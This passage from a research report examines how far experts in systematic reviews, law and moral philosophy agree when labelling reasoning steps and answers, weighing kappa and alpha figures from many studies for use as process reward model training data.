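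Reviewers can also agree on the verdict without agreeing on the steps. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, two reviewers independently assessed 31 machine-learning studies and gave 30 of them the same overall rating, but they gave the same answer to only 52.8% of the signalling questions. Almost every study fell into one overall category, so the reviewers could reach the same rating for different reasons. Their step labels would be much less consistent training data for a process reward model than the 30 out of 31 figure suggests.

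### Peer review

Peer reviewers comment on particular claims, experiments and methods, so their reviews are a possible source of expert labels on specific points. In *When Reviews Disagree*, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of reviews of the same machine-learning papers. Six doctoral students in the field marked passages where the two reviewers contradicted each other, and graded each contradiction from 1 (weak or implicit) to 3 (direct and strong), with 0 for no real contradiction.

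The students who graded contradictions between reviewers' comments had an average kappa of 0.64. By grade, kappa was 0.81 for no contradiction, 0.72 for strong contradictions and 0.47 for weak ones, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. In one borderline case, a reviewer called the evaluation "a good start" and another wrote that the experiments were "extensively evaluated". Some students saw two positive comments, but the final label was a weak contradiction because "a good start" implies that more work is needed. The students had trained for several rounds against labels from two senior researchers, who also settled difficult cases, so untrained readers would probably agree less.

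This is agreement about what reviewers wrote, not agreement between reviewers about a paper. The reviewers contradicted each other in 352 of the 800 pairs, but that isn't a rate for peer review in general because the researchers had used a language model to pick out pairs that looked contradictory. The university instructors in Zyska and colleagues' study came closer to judging the same points independently, although they were grading students' proposals. They agreed least about research methodology.

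### Where agreement is high and where it is low

Risk-of-bias studies are especially helpful because the same reviewers answer different kinds of question about the same trials. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares ratings from different reviews of the same physical therapy trials, and *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* reports agreement on asthma trials. Both used the original Cochrane tool.

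| What the reviewer judges | Physical therapy trials (kappa) | Asthma trials (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial randomised people | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Whether staff could foresee the next assignment | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Whether missing outcome data matter | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Whether the authors reported results selectively | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Other sources of bias | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Agreement tends to be higher when the reviewer can look for a specific statement in the trial report, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence. It is lower when the reviewer has to work out what is missing and how much it matters. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* shows the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.62 on randomisation and −0.04 on other bias. Its overall kappa was 0.02, mainly because the Cochrane reviewers rated 45 of the 108 trials as high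 risk where the external reviewers said "unclear". The Cochrane reviewers also gave more low-risk ratings, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. The two groups seem to have drawn different conclusions from incomplete reports.

Annotators sometimes know the same facts but lack a shared rule for judging them. In the physical therapy comparison, kappa was −0.04 on whether a trial had kept participants and staff from knowing who got which treatment. This blinding is often impossible with exercise, and readers can usually tell whether a trial used it. But *RoB 2* notes that users of the original tool were confused about whether a trial without it should automatically count as high risk.

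Sun and colleagues' results suggest that shared knowledge also matters. In biology, the subject with the lowest agreement, 43.5% of the errors involved wrong background knowledge, compared with 19.6% in physics and 13.0% in chemistry. Annotators can't always check such a step against the problem itself. But four subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and annotators may disagree even about steps that can be proved right or wrong. All three annotators agreed on 76.2% of the deductive logic solutions, the same share as in biology. Those solutions were also the longest, averaging 21 steps, which left more chances for mistakes.

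Assessors seem to agree less on an overall judgment than on the separate points behind it. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* reports agreement on ROBIS, a tool for judging whole reviews. In all four of its areas, assessors agreed less on the summary judgment than on any of the questions before it. For data collection, the questions scored between 0.65 and 0.88 and the summary scored 0.55. These are AC1 and AC2 values on scales with different numbers of options, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the scooter example, where two lawyers could agree on the bylaw's wording and what the scooter does, yet disagree about the conclusion.

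Better instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. For *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues spent about 40 hours practising with RoB 2 and writing instructions for one review. With the instructions, their agreement was 0.11 on the first five studies and 0.42 on the next eleven, and the time per study fell from nearly three hours to 41 minutes. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Even with the instructions, agreement on individual areas ranged from none to almost perfect.

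## How far do lawyers agree on steps of legal reasoning?

Few studies have lawyers judge whether a step in a legal argument is sound. Most have labellers decide a related question, such as what a court said, whether an answer contains a required step, or whether an answer's conclusions match the court's. Chance-corrected agreement in these studies ranges from 0.09 to 0.87, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in what the labellers had to decide.

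### What did the court say?

Recording the contents of a decision is the least interpretive task. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, built the MSLR dataset from 1,389 Chinese insider trading decisions. They recorded each decision in a template that follows a common order for legal arguments: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Graduate students filled in the template for more than 900 cases. A language model then filled it in for the full set, and legal experts reviewed its entries.

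The template yields about 43 entries per decision, which the paper calls step-level labels. Some record legal reasoning, such as which kind of insider the person was or which provisions applied. Others give the person's gender and year of birth, the name of the stock or the size of the fine.

The students trained for two weeks and had to reach 95% agreement with a professor's annotations on 50 trial cases. Two of them then annotated each case independently, and a third reviewed their work and settled the differences. Agreement on the students' cases, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.832. The paper doesn't say whether that figure was calculated before or after the third student's review.

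So trained students can agree closely on what a decision records, but none of them had to judge whether its reasoning was good. The single alpha also pools years of birth with legal classifications. Yu and colleagues separate entries that need an exact match, such as dates and amounts, from those that can match in meaning, such as how the person obtained the information. Agreement on the second group alone would be more relevant to step-quality labels, and it may well be lower.

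A fixed template also gives everyone the same items to fill in. Without one, lawyers may not even agree on how many arguments a text contains. When annotators marked the arguments in 50 cases, they found the same number in only one. This may overstate their disagreement about the law, since they could have divided the same reasoning in different places.

### Is the step there, and how good is it?

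The closest legal equivalent to a step-quality label comes from a small study of the European Court of Human Rights. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases about freedom of expression and asked it to reason its way to a prediction. The Court's own case law sets out four steps for such cases:

1. **Interference:** did the state restrict the applicant's freedom of expression?
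2. **Lawfulness:** did the restriction have a basis in the country's own law?
3. **Legitimate aim:** did it serve one of the aims that the Convention lists, such as public safety?
4. **Necessity:** was it necessary in a democratic society, which includes asking whether it was proportionate?

Three senior law students with extensive training in the Court's case law rated the answers independently, under an expert's supervision. For each case they saw the facts, the Court's assessment and two of the model's answers side by side. They marked whether each step was present, then scored how comprehensive it was against the Court's version, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. They also scored each whole answer for conciseness.

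Raw agreement on whether a step was present was 97%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.14. (The 97% appears to be agreement between pairs of students. All three agreed on 229 of the 240 steps, or 95.4%.) Raina and colleagues attribute the low kappa to lopsided labels, since nearly every step was present. Their reported averages support this explanation, because they imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times in 720 judgments, seven times for lawfulness and six for necessity.

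But those 13 labels also show that the students rarely agreed on which steps were missing. The three never all marked the same step as missing, and two of them did so only twice. When one student marked a step as missing, the chance that each of the others had also marked it was about 15%. These examples are too few to show how well law students in general would spot a gap. The 97% mostly reflects how reliably GPT-5.4 goes through the four steps.

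The scores for comprehensiveness matter more, because they are about quality. Here alpha was only 0.09, although two students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues again call agreement strong and attribute the low alpha to the clustering of scores near the top of the scale. But the 87% is weak evidence of agreement, because chance could produce a similar figure. If two students gave 45% fives, 40% fours, 10% threes and 5% twos at random, their average would be about the same as the real one, and their scores would be within one point of each other more than 80% of the time.

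The three students did, however, agree on how the researchers' three prompts ranked. Each gave the highest average score to the prompt that spelled out the four steps and the lowest to the prompt with no guidance. Averaging over many steps can reveal a difference between prompts even if the individual scores are too noisy to train on.

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, one of the cases, suggests how careful students might score the same step differently. A prison had withheld internet printouts that relatives sent to a prisoner. On lawfulness, one model-written answer relied on a Turkish judge's finding that withholding some of the documents had been unlawful, and said that this "strongly supports" a finding of unlawfulness. The Court had accepted that there was a legal basis because the parties didn't dispute it, but the model had never seen their submissions. A student who compares the step strictly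 with the Court's would mark it down for reaching a different result. Another might excuse the result because the model lacked that information, but mark the step down for being vague. A third might give credit for a fuller discussion than the Court's own. The instruction to score comprehensiveness "compared to the court's assessment" doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Model judges that agree with one another

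Raina and colleagues gave the same task to three model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models agreed with each other far more than the students did on comprehensiveness (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but no more than the students on conciseness (0.08 against 0.11), where DeepSeek scored generously and Claude strictly.

Some of the models' advantage on comprehensiveness may come from the steps they marked as missing. They did this more often than the students, and every missing step scores 0. Several models can easily agree that a step is missing, and because most scores are 4 or 5, a shared 0 can raise their measured agreement a lot.

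Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average of the students' scores, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The paper concludes that the model judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern of their own instead of following human judgment. Some evidence supports a shared pattern. The students found the most serious shortcomings in the necessity step, where a court has to weigh competing interests, while the models scored the legitimate-aim step lowest for two of the three prompts.

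The weak correlations are poorer evidence, because the students' average is unreliable. If one student's score has a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly tracked whatever the students had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48. This calculation is rough because it treats alpha as reliability, and the two aren't quite the same. Still, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks fairly high compared with a maximum of about 0.48.

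The same problem also weakens the paper's finding that comprehensiveness had almost no relation to whether the model predicted the Court's decision correctly (a correlation of 0.08). The finding may be true, but scores this noisy would hide all but a strong relationship. The last instruction in the expert-written prompt is also backwards, at least as printed in the appendix, because it tells the model to predict a violation if the restriction *was* necessary.

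### Does this passage apply the rule?

French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), legally trained readers tried to identify these implicit citations. For each item, they read one or two sentences from a judgment alongside an article and decided whether the passage applied that article's rule. They had to work out what the court was doing in the passage, as a labeller must do with a reasoning step before judging whether it is sound, but they didn't judge whether the court reasoned well.

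Two of the paper's authors, both trained in French civil law, independently labelled all 1,015 pairs. A third author with the same training settled the disputes. The first two labelled as follows:

| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1: yes** | 425 | 83 |
| **Reader 1: no** | 256 | 251 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, so raw agreement is 676 / 1,015, or 0.666. Reader 1 said yes to 508 pairs (50.0%) and reader 2 to 681 (67.1%). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

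$$P_e = 0.500 \times 0.671 + 0.500 \times 0.329 = 0.500$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.666 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.33$$

Lopsided labels can't explain this result, because reader 1 split the pairs evenly between the two labels, reader 2 split them about two to one, and the readers disagreed on a third of the pairs.

Reader 2 was clearly more lenient than reader 1, but that explains only about half of their disagreements. If they had ranked the pairs identically and differed only in where they drew the line, they would have disagreed on 173 pairs, all accepted by reader 2 and rejected by reader 1. They actually disagreed on 339, including 83 that reader 1 accepted and reader 2 rejected.

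The third reader rejected 314 of the 339 disputed pairs (92.6%). Floro and colleagues point out that this reader sided with reader 1 in 73.5% of disputes. This is weak evidence of who was right, because reader 1 had said no in 256 of the 339 disputes, so a third reader who always said no would have sided with reader 1 in 75.5% of them.

The resulting gold label is close to "yes only if both readers said yes". It has 450 positives, made up of the 425 undisputed ones and 25 others. An adjudicator who accepted every disputed pair would have produced 764 positives.

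### Fact or law?

The third reader also gave reasons for the rejections. In 147 disputes (43.4% of the total), the reason was that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims, and in another 61 (18.0%), that a special set of rules applied instead of the Civil Code article. The first two readers may have had other reasons for their labels, but these categories give some idea of what made the passages difficult.

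In one disputed pair, the article allows a party to a contract to withhold performance if the other side's failure to perform is "sufficiently serious". The judgment says that nobody had established that a garage was permanently without electricity, so it wasn't justified in withholding its own performance entirely. Reader 1 said no. Reader 2 said yes, and the adjudicator agreed, because the court was using the facts about the electricity to decide whether the failure was serious enough. The first half of the sentence looks like a finding of fact, but it carries the legal conclusion in the second half. (Floro and colleagues relate such cases to what Hart called open texture, the uncertain edge of a general legal term.)

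In another pair, the disagreement was about which rules governed the case. The court called a copy of a credit offer only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in an article of the Civil Code. Reader 2 thought the court was applying that article. Reader 1 objected that consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the adjudicator agreed. Both readers knew what the phrase meant but disagreed about where the judge had taken it from. The judge didn't give a source in that passage.

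These pairs were unusually hard because the researchers had used OpenAI's o3 to filter a much larger pool and kept only those it classified as implicit citations. As a check, the same two readers labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. Reader 1 said no to all 100 and reader 2 to 98, so raw agreement was 98%, compared with 67% on the pairs o3 had kept. Kappa for the rejected pairs is 0 because reader 1 used only one label. None of these figures measures how far the two would agree on passages drawn at random from French judgments.

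### Do models fail where lawyers disagree?

Floro and colleagues trained several models on the gold labels, and the best combination of these models wrongly labelled 66 pairs "yes". The lawyers had disputed 45 (68%) of those pairs. Disputed pairs make up 33% of the whole dataset, so the researchers describe the errors as heavily concentrated among them.

That comparison exaggerates the effect. False positives can occur only where the gold label is no, and the strict adjudication gave most disputed pairs that label. It is fairer to compare the disputed pairs' share of false positives, 68%, with their share of negatives, 56% (314 of 565). The error rate is 14.3% on disputed negatives and 8.4% on undisputed ones. This difference is statistically significant for the combination and for seven of the nine individual models tested, and it remains after controlling for text length and the words that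 passage and article share.

On the disputed pairs, all 45 of the model's answers that were counted as errors match the label of a trained lawyer, because one of the two original readers had said yes to each pair. Similar wording may have misled the model, as the third reader thought it sometimes misled reader 2, or the model may have learned a looser reading that some lawyers share.

When two models are tested against a single lawyer's answers, the choice of lawyer can even reverse which model scores higher. Google's Gemma-2-27B output "yes" for 94% of the pairs, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B for only 22%. LLaMA was more accurate against the gold label, by 65% to 49%, but Gemma was more accurate against reader 2, by 69% to 47%. Neither model seems to have been very good at the task, since most of the reversal comes from how often each output "yes".

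### Which facts does the outcome depend on?

Lawyers also have to select the facts that support an argument. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested whether two specialists would select the same ones. One had been a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting law professor who had been a trainee there. They read the facts of a case and, for each right the applicant said the state had violated, predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. They did not label steps of reasoning.

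The two experts first worked through ten pilot cases and refined the guidelines. On 40 further cases, which gave 76 combinations of case and right, their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

Matching individual words is a demanding test. The facts of a case averaged 2,764 words, of which one expert highlighted an average of 485 and the other 373. At those averages, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that about 150 of the highlighted words were the same. Agreement could be lower because the experts marked different mentions of the same event, or because one marked a whole sentence and the other only its main clause. But Xu and colleagues note that two experts can highlight the same fact for different reasons, so the overlap may hide some disagreement.

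The researchers then worked with the experts on a taxonomy of why such labels differ. It divides the causes into those in the material and those in the annotator:

- **In the material:** the law may support several interpretations; the court's account of the facts may be repetitive or unclear; or the task may leave out information that the annotators need.
- **In the annotator:** people make slips or struggle with the software; they bring different experience and opinions; and their views, or the law itself, may change over time.

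Xu and colleagues looked for measurable signs of some of these causes and compared the experts' agreement with and without them. Missing information was most clearly associated with lower agreement. The Court's database had left out some secondary complaints. The researchers added them to the experts' lists, but the lists didn't say which complaint was the main one. Kappa averaged 0.09 for these added complaints and 0.28 for the others. Kappa was also lower for the right to a fair trial (0.15 against 0.26). That article has many parts, and the experts knew only that the applicant had invoked the article, not which part. Agreement was lower when the facts were longer, but higher when the judges themselves had split.

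These are associations in a small sample, and the 76 combinations aren't independent, since several can come from the same case. They still suggest that some of the disagreement came from what the question left out. Two lawyers might reasonably look for different facts if they know that an applicant complains of an unfair trial but not whether the complaint is about delay or access to a lawyer.

The models in the study agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues estimated which words had influenced each model's prediction and compared them with the words each expert had highlighted. Kappa was between about 0.09 and 0.12, and it was barely different for the models that predicted outcomes more accurately.

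### Does the answer match the court's?

Agreement is much higher when a court has already decided what counts as correct. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn Korean judgments into lists of the issues in dispute, with the court's conclusion on each. In one insurance case, the issues included whether a death had an external cause, such as choking, or came from an existing medical condition. The resulting dataset, LEGIT, asks whether a model's answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. (The researchers also use the lists as a reward in training.)

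Two independent groups of licensed, practising Korean lawyers assessed model answers to 44 problems and reached an alpha of 0.87, the highest in any of the legal studies here. But they were judging whether the answers agreed with the court, not whether the reasoning was sound. A lawyer who thought the court had got the medical evidence wrong would still have to mark an answer as correct if it matched the court's decision.

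The scoring method also raises alpha, which is calculated on a total out of 10. Five of those points depend only on whether the answer predicts the court's final order, and two lawyers should hardly ever disagree about that. If half the answers got the order right, and the lawyers' scores for the issues had a standard deviation of 1.5 points but were uncorrelated, alpha for the total would still be about 0.74. The lawyers probably did agree on the issues to a good extent, but only separate figures for each issue could show how far.

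Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge had discretion over what to order, such as the length of a prison sentence. By contrast, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, chose 15 appeals because the judges had split on them. A grader using a list of issues drawn from the majority judgment in one of those appeals would mark the dissenting judge's conclusion incorrect.

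When given the court's answers, the stronger commercial models agreed fairly well with the lawyers, with alphas of 0.62 to 0.74. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested had an alpha of only 0.20. The main difference was in strictness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Lee and colleagues examined closely, often gave credit for a legal concept that resembled the right one, while the lawyers accepted only the right one. It rarely made the opposite mistake.

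Agreement on whole answers and documents falls between these extremes. *LEXam* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.49 for answers to law-exam questions. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where legal experts judged whether documents describing AI systems complied with European rules, alpha was 0.651. These figures don't show how far lawyers agree on steps, because people can agree on the whole without agreeing on the parts, as with the risk-of-bias ratings.

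### Does a weak model make agreement easy?

Annotators of legal reasoning chains reached a kappa of 0.82 in one case, which looks as high as any result in mathematics. However, they annotated only ten chains, which came from a weak model.

Such a model might misquote the rule or contradict the facts it has just read. In the scooter argument, a similar error would be misquoting the bylaw in step 1, which any careful reader can check. Lawyers could agree on every error of that kind and still disagree about whether a scooter is a vehicle. The choice of material can greatly affect how often readers agree. In the French study, the same two readers, answering the same question, agreed on 98% of the pairs that o3 had rejected and on 67% of those it had accepted.

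Frequent errors would also make the labels more balanced, which raises kappa even if raw agreement stays the same. Ten chains is a very small sample. If the chains contained 50 steps in total, half of them bad, a kappa of 0.82 would mean four or five disagreements, and three more would lower it to about 0.70.

So obvious errors are a likely explanation, though ten chains can't confirm it. A direct test would have the same lawyers label steps from both weak and strong models without knowing which model wrote each step. If agreement on the strong models' errors stayed near 0.82, the explanation would be wrong. The test is important because a process reward model for law would have to score steps from current models such as GPT-5.4. The structure of those steps is nearly always right, and the doubts are about how well the model has weighed the case.

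The table gives the main figures for judgments of legal texts and model answers. Only the two rows on steps contain judgments of each step of a model's reasoning, and students made those judgments.

| What the labellers judged | Labellers | Unit | Agreement | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a decision records (Yu and colleagues) | Trained graduate students, two per case plus a reviewer | Template entry, about 43 per decision | Alpha 0.832 | Not stated |
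| Whether a step is present (Raina and colleagues) | Three supervised senior law students | Step in a model's answer | 97% raw, kappa 0.14 | Independent ratings |
| How comprehensive the step is (Raina and colleagues) | The same students | Step in a model's answer | 87% within one point, alpha 0.09 | Independent ratings |
| Whether a passage applies an article (Floro and colleagues) | Two legally trained authors | Passage paired with an article | 66.6% raw, kappa 0.33 | Before adjudication |
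| Which facts support the predicted outcome (Xu and colleagues) | Two human rights law experts | Word in the facts of a case | Mean kappa 0.24 | After a shared pilot on other cases |
| Whether an answer covers the issues and matches the court (Lee and colleagues) | Two groups of licensed lawyers | Total score for a model's answer | Alpha 0.87 | Independent groups |

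## How far do ethicists agree on what makes a moral argument sound?

Ethicists who label a reasoning step have no court decision to compare it with, whereas lawyers often do. People who agree about what to do may also disagree about why.

Suppose a woman promised her late father that she would never sell his house. Her son now needs expensive medical treatment, and she asks a model whether she may sell. The model answers that the promise matters and so does her son's health, but that breaking the promise can no longer hurt her father, so it counts for less and she may sell. Two ethicists could disagree about three things here:

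- **The verdict:** may she sell the house?
- **The considerations:** do the promise and her son's health both matter, and has the model missed anything, such as a brother who still lives there?
- **The inference:** does the promise count for less because breaking it can't hurt her father?

Both ethicists might accept the two considerations and the conclusion that she may sell. One ethicist could still reject the inference, believing that promises bind people even when breaking them hurts no one. A label for the quality of that step has to record whether an ethicist accepts the inference, and there is less data on this kind of judgment than on the other two.

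### Same verdict, different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on verdicts and on reasons in the same set of cases. They selected 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, and three annotators from a pool of five independently judged each one. For some scenarios, the annotators decided whether an action was wrong and, if so, picked one or more principles from a list of ten that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. For others, they decided whether somebody's excuse for not doing a duty was reasonable, then chose a main reason and sometimes principles as well.

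| What the annotators chose | Measure | Between humans | Between leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all scenarios | Raw agreement | 0.881 | 0.912 |
| Main reason, fairness scenarios | Raw agreement | 0.727 | 0.760 |
| Main reason, excuse scenarios | Raw agreement | 0.632 | 0.767 |
| Principles, right-and-wrong scenarios | Overlap | 0.420 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuse scenarios | Overlap | 0.265 | 0.478 |

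The humans' agreement on verdicts was also fairly high after correction for chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.755). Overlap is a stricter measure, which divides the number of principles both people chose by the number either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is a third. People also had more principles than verdicts to choose from, which lowers agreement further. But an overlap of 0.420 is still unimpressive. Harm made up 41% of all the choices in those scenarios, so two people who each picked one principle at random, in line with the overall frequencies, would have an average overlap of roughly 0.25.

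One scenario pairs the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two called it irrelevant because stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll. Every model also rejected it, but called it morally wrong. A dataset that recorded only verdicts would show perfect agreement between the humans and the models on this scenario.

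Machidon and colleagues don't treat the low overlap as an annotation failure, because an act can be both harmful and dishonest. This is reasonable, but it also limits what the overlap can show about disagreement. An annotator who picks "harm" hasn't rejected "honesty" and might accept it if a colleague suggested it. To find out, researchers would have to show each annotator the others' reasons and ask whether they are acceptable.

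These annotators also can't stand in for ethicists. Machidon and colleagues describe them as sharing a broadly Central European background, but don't say whether they had trained in philosophy. The annotators judged scenarios of a sentence or two, with no chain of reasoning to label. Trained philosophers might agree more about reasons because they share a vocabulary, or less because they draw finer distinctions.

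### What should a good answer consider?

The largest collection of expert judgments about moral reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates (the paper counts law degrees among these), and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each one from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A rubric for the house dilemma might give +3 for recognising that a promise can outlive the person who received it, and −2 for telling the woman that her feelings about the promise are silly.

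About 39% of the 23,018 criteria concern identifying what is morally relevant, and 24% concern the logic of the reasoning, such as how it handles conflicts between considerations. The rest concern clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harmful advice.

A second expert with a record of writing good rubrics then reviewed each one and could add or edit criteria, and the research team checked the result. Chiu and colleagues say that this brings at least two perspectives to every rubric, but the second expert was editing a colleague's draft, so any agreement between the two wasn't independent. In describing the process, they don't report how many criteria the reviewers changed, or how far two ethicists' rubrics would have overlapped if written separately. The finished rubric doesn't show where the two experts differed.

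The paper reports one figure for independent agreement, a kappa of 0.75. Two experts separately judged whether three models' answers to 100 of the dilemmas met each criterion, a total of 7,176 pairs of answer and criterion. They applied a standard that someone else had set, as did the Korean lawyers who compared answers with a court's conclusions. So the figure shows that experts can largely agree on whether an answer meets a rubric's criteria, but it doesn't measure whether they agree on what those criteria should be.

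A smaller experiment on 30 of the dilemmas provides indirect evidence. Six experts wrote essays of about 500 words at low, medium and high quality, each defending a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusion. A model judge then scored all the essays against the rubrics. The two sets of high-quality essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, and the essays written to be worse scored lower. This suggests that ethicists can write a standard for good reasoning that doesn't simply reward their own verdict, although a small bias could easily go undetected in 30 cases.

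But even the good essays fell well short of the maximum of 1. The experts who wrote them tried to argue well, but still left out much of what other experts considered important. The word limit probably explains part of the gap, since 500 words leaves little room for more than 20 criteria. The rest may come from experts disagreeing about what a good argument needs.

### Would a different rubric do as well?

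Chiu and colleagues concluded from their rubrics that current models have serious weaknesses in moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that much of the problem lies in the test. A model that answers a dilemma has to choose which points to make, while a philosopher who writes a rubric is trying to list all the important ones. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done.

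Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0% of the philosophers' rubrics, weighted by each criterion's importance, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5.4's and 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72 out of 100 against the philosophers' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can produce most of the relevant considerations but don't include them all in one answer.

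A language model rather than a philosopher judged whether each point was covered, and it may have credited too many. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the points, and another small model beat Gemini. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge. The scores could also be high because a long list of general points about honesty, harm and the people affected matches most of what anyone writes about any dilemma. Scoring each answer against the rubric for a different dilemma would show how much of the 81% comes from such points.

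The comparison also needs a second philosopher. If two philosophers working separately covered only 70% of each other's rubrics, the models' 89% would be remarkably high and would also suggest that the rubrics had converged on safe, general points. If the philosophers covered 95%, the models would still be missing something.

The philosophers' and the models' rubrics also each included points that the other lacked. On 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most points of their own, the rubrics of 11 models had 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' had 2,542 that the models' lacked, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Most of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom, balanced framing or admitting uncertainty, and without these categories the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about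 consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions might not count as substantive moral considerations.

Their other argument is about how the criteria were worded. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. Some had combined two requirements, such as "suitable and humane", or had required an answer to make a point in a particular way. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

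The two models that did the rewriting were also scored, but they gained about as much as the others, so there is no sign that their rewrites favoured them. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because a general demand is nearly always easier to meet than the specific one it replaces. The new rubrics also separate models less well. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The rewrite removed noise if the philosophers had added the details out of habit, but it removed part of what the test was meant to measure if a detail distinguished reasoning well about a consideration from just mentioning it. The philosophers who wrote the criteria would be best placed to say which details mattered.

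Most ethicists presumably accept any criterion that most good answers would meet, so an expert who follows the rule of writing only such criteria has to leave out contested considerations. Rubrics written this way will tend to make ethicists look more united than they are.

Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how humans would score on the same task. The expert essays in *MoReBench* come close to providing that comparison, but the scale of their scores is unclear. The paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, while its text describes a scale from 0 to 100. The essays' average of 0.53 could therefore mean 53 out of 100, lower than any of the 13 models before the rewrite, or about 77, slightly higher than all of them.

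### Does naming a moral theory help?

If ethicists disagree because they hold different theories, telling them which theory to use could reduce the disagreement. A separate part of *MoReBench* does this with 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Experts write rubrics for reasoning strictly within one theory, such as Bentham's utilitarianism, in which the rightness of an act depends on its total good and bad consequences, or Kant's ethics, in which it depends on whether everyone could act on the same principle.

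In the house example, naming the theory would largely settle the disputed step. A Benthamite should accept that the promise counts for less if breaking it hurts nobody, while a Kantian should reject the step. But two Benthamites could still disagree about whether breaking such promises weakens people's trust in one another, and two Kantians could disagree about how to describe the woman's principle. "Break a promise when keeping it is too great a burden" sounds hard to defend as a principle for everyone, but "sell what you inherit to save a child's health" sounds much easier to defend.

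Naming a theory also changes the question. The label now means "sound for a Kantian", and an ethicist can give it without thinking that Kant was right. This may be useful for training a model to reason within a theory that the user chooses, but it leaves open whether the step is sound. (John Rawls thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about questions like this.)

How much disagreement the instruction removes is unknown. Each theory has its own 30 dilemmas, and the paper gives no agreement figures for these rubrics. It reports that models scored higher on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning (65.9% and 64.8%) than on virtue ethics (58.0%), but these scores don't measure agreement among ethicists. To measure the instruction's effect, pairs of ethicists would have to write rubrics separately for the same dilemmas, with and without a named theory.

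### Judging the steps themselves

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closest to labelling the quality of individual reasoning steps. In the study, models answered moral questions in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. Three graduate research assistants who had studied moral philosophy or ethics then did three tasks. For each task, each assistant had 30 items, 20 of them shared.

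In one task, the three raters scored the coherence of whole four-step answers from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation was 0.395 for a single rater, which implies about 0.66 for the average of all three.

However, Huang and colleagues report problems with the rating form. Its instructions were to give lower scores to answers that switched between moral theories, but only 23 of the assistants' 90 ratings fell in the recommended range. Answers that kept to one theory and answers that switched most both averaged 81.2. The assistants gave exactly 80 on 35 occasions, and such clustering makes a low correlation more likely.

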